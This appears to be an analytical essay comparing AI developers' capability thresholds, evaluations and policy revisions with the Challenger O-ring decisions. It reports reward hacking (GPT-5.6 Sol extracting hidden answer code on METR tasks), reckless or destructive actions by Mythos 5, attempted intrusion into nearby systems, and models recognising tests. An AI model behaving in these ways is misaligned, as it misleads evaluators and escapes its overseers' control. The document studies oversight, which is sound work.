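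The ruling on new weapons was closer. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic tested this with a harmless exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and all six teams had Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

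If the two groups had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result therefore does not show that generalists did better, but it is hard to reconcile with specialists keeping a large advantage. Anthropic called it the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test. The company still concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. It described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

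The wording of the threshold may have affected the outcome. Anthropic revised it on 26 May, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. According to an unofficial copy by hugobowne, in *CB Threat Models*, the old version covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to meeting the old definition. The new one requires the model to replace a rare specialist.

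Anthropic called the change a clarification (ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). The unofficial copy partly supports this, because its explanation of the old threshold already refers to performance at a world-leading expert's level. The current version is also stricter in one respect, since it covers weapons about as deadly as COVID-19 as well as far deadlier ones.

The ruling made less practical difference than it might seem. Anthropic plans to protect a CB-2 model by extending its existing kind of protections to more uses, and it added new biology classifiers to Fable 5 anyway. For the whole industry, it recommends going further, with security that could stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic admitted that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

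In September, Anthropic concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty". An independent review by MCNAIR pointed out that such conclusions depend heavily on tests run by people, and that the newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

### One set of test runs and three answers

How a test is scored can matter as much as how a threshold is worded. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer.

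The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. If testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 percent and the time horizon is under eight hours. If they throw out the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent, and the horizon is about eight hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer than eight hours.

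METR calculated the actual time horizon in all three ways. Suppose a safety policy required stronger safeguards at a hypothetical limit of 40 hours.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 percent interval (hours) | Compared with a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | Below, by a factor of 3.5 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Above, by a factor of 1.8 |
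| As success | Over 270 | Not given | Above, by a factor of at least 6.8 |

Under METR's usual rule, the developer could claim a factor of safety of 3.5, slightly higher than the one Thiokol claimed for the O-rings. But the top of the interval is exactly at the limit, and the model exceeds the limit under either of the other rules. The longest test tasks take a person about a day (Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*), well short of the 40-hour limit, so any reading near 40 hours would be an extrapolation, like the estimates of O-ring damage at 31 degrees.

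None of the three rules is clearly right for a danger limit. METR's usual rule measures whether a model can do the work as asked, but finding hidden code is itself a skill that could be dangerous. Exploiting a bug in a test, however, does not show that a model could do a week of legitimate work. The developer would need to choose the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise someone could choose a rule to fit the results, much as Thiokol worked out its "allowable" erosion after finding the damage.

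METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

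Testers can also disagree for reasons other than cheating. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed little or no progress in biology. Of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses.

### How Anthropic loosened its commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

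Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is in the lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. It may also pause in other situations. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits to certain protections regardless of what competitors do, including its existing safeguards for models that reach the weapons thresholds.

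The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a pause by one company might not reduce the total risk. But both promises depend on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether they apply. Anthropic openly gave competitive pressure as a reason for changing its commitments and did not claim that its models had become safer. In contrast, NASA based its waivers of the O-ring constraint on a claim that the joint was safe, and the Rogers Commission had to infer a commercial motive behind Thiokol's reversal.

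Anthropic also made other changes close to releases. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, it stopped requiring the safeguards for such models to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was many users getting around the safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing the weights. About six weeks earlier, it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company that May.

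A rule change just before a release is suspicious because the company may be relaxing a rule that it is about to fail. But staff also apply the rules most closely around a release, and discover flaws in how they are written. Some revisions have strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

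### Where the Shuttle comparison holds

An O-ring fails at some depth of erosion, even if no one knows that depth. By contrast, a company sets an AI capability threshold and can move it without changing how dangerous the model is. A model can therefore score just under the threshold and be unsafe, or just over it and be far from causing a disaster.

Critics think this gives developers too much control over the standard. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, point out that society came to accept risk thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, while industry labs and safety organizations, influenced by talk of an arms race, have proposed most of the thresholds for AI. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the labs' policies fall short of basic risk assessment in mature fields, even though AI could do far more harm and a model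 might actively undermine its own assessment.

AI developers also have no standard like that of the O-ring design, which allowed no erosion. They expect each model to be more capable than the last, so a high score on a biology test is not a departure from the design, and Vaughan's normalization of deviance does not fit these scores well.

The idea fits a model's behavior better, because developers intend their models to follow instructions, stay within their assigned tasks and report their work truthfully. Cheating on a test or deceiving a researcher therefore departs from the design, as a burned seal did on the shuttle. Companies often assess such behavior by comparing a model with earlier ones. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable in behavior to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, although Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In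 July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". That wording is uncomfortably close to NASA's "within experience base", because a fault can persist from one model to the next and never count as new.

There are important differences, though. Anthropic publishes the faults, and it compares each model with earlier ones for which it has written a fuller risk assessment. It also reports when it thinks a risk has grown. For example, it judged the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be low for Mythos 5, "but higher than for any previous model". When OpenAI found unacceptable behavior in GPT-6.1 Astra, it canceled the release. But the blogger thezvi argues that stable scores mean developers are losing ground, because the challenges grow and the tests become more misleading as models improve.

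An O-ring's condition did not depend on whether anyone was inspecting it, but AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that evaluators then have to work out how the model would behave in real use. METR regarded GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior as partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behavior, and wrote that much cleaner results from later models might worry it more. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into nearby systems in 56 percent of trials of one test, while GPT-6 Astra had never tried. Better training may well explain the improvement, but the test cannot rule out that Astra recognized it was being tested.

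### Whether deadlines changed any reading

None of the companies' published accounts shows that a release date changed how a company interpreted a test result. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because the companies wrote the accounts, usually to accompany a release. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, could read internal memos and question the people who wrote them.

There is better evidence that hurrying has affected the quality of tests. Anthropic once required a full round of testing every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter schedule had forced staff to put frequency ahead of quality. It had also finished one round three days late to improve the results. That deadline came from its safety policy, not from a launch.

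The launch of Fable 5 is the most direct evidence that a company changed its safeguards to release sooner. Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on making its classifiers robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", leaving their precision for later. This choice favored safety over users' convenience, since imprecise classifiers mostly affect users by blocking harmless requests.

OpenAI's delays are evidence that a company can postpone a launch. It also delayed its largest training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, but the timing alone doesn't prove OpenAI's motives, just as the Node 2 deadline alone didn't prove NASA's.

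Outsiders could more easily check for the influence of deadlines if companies set their scoring rules and threshold wording before testing and published every later change with its date. Anthropic already keeps a dated log of changes to its policy, so outsiders can see that it revised the CB-2 threshold 14 days before it released Mythos 5.
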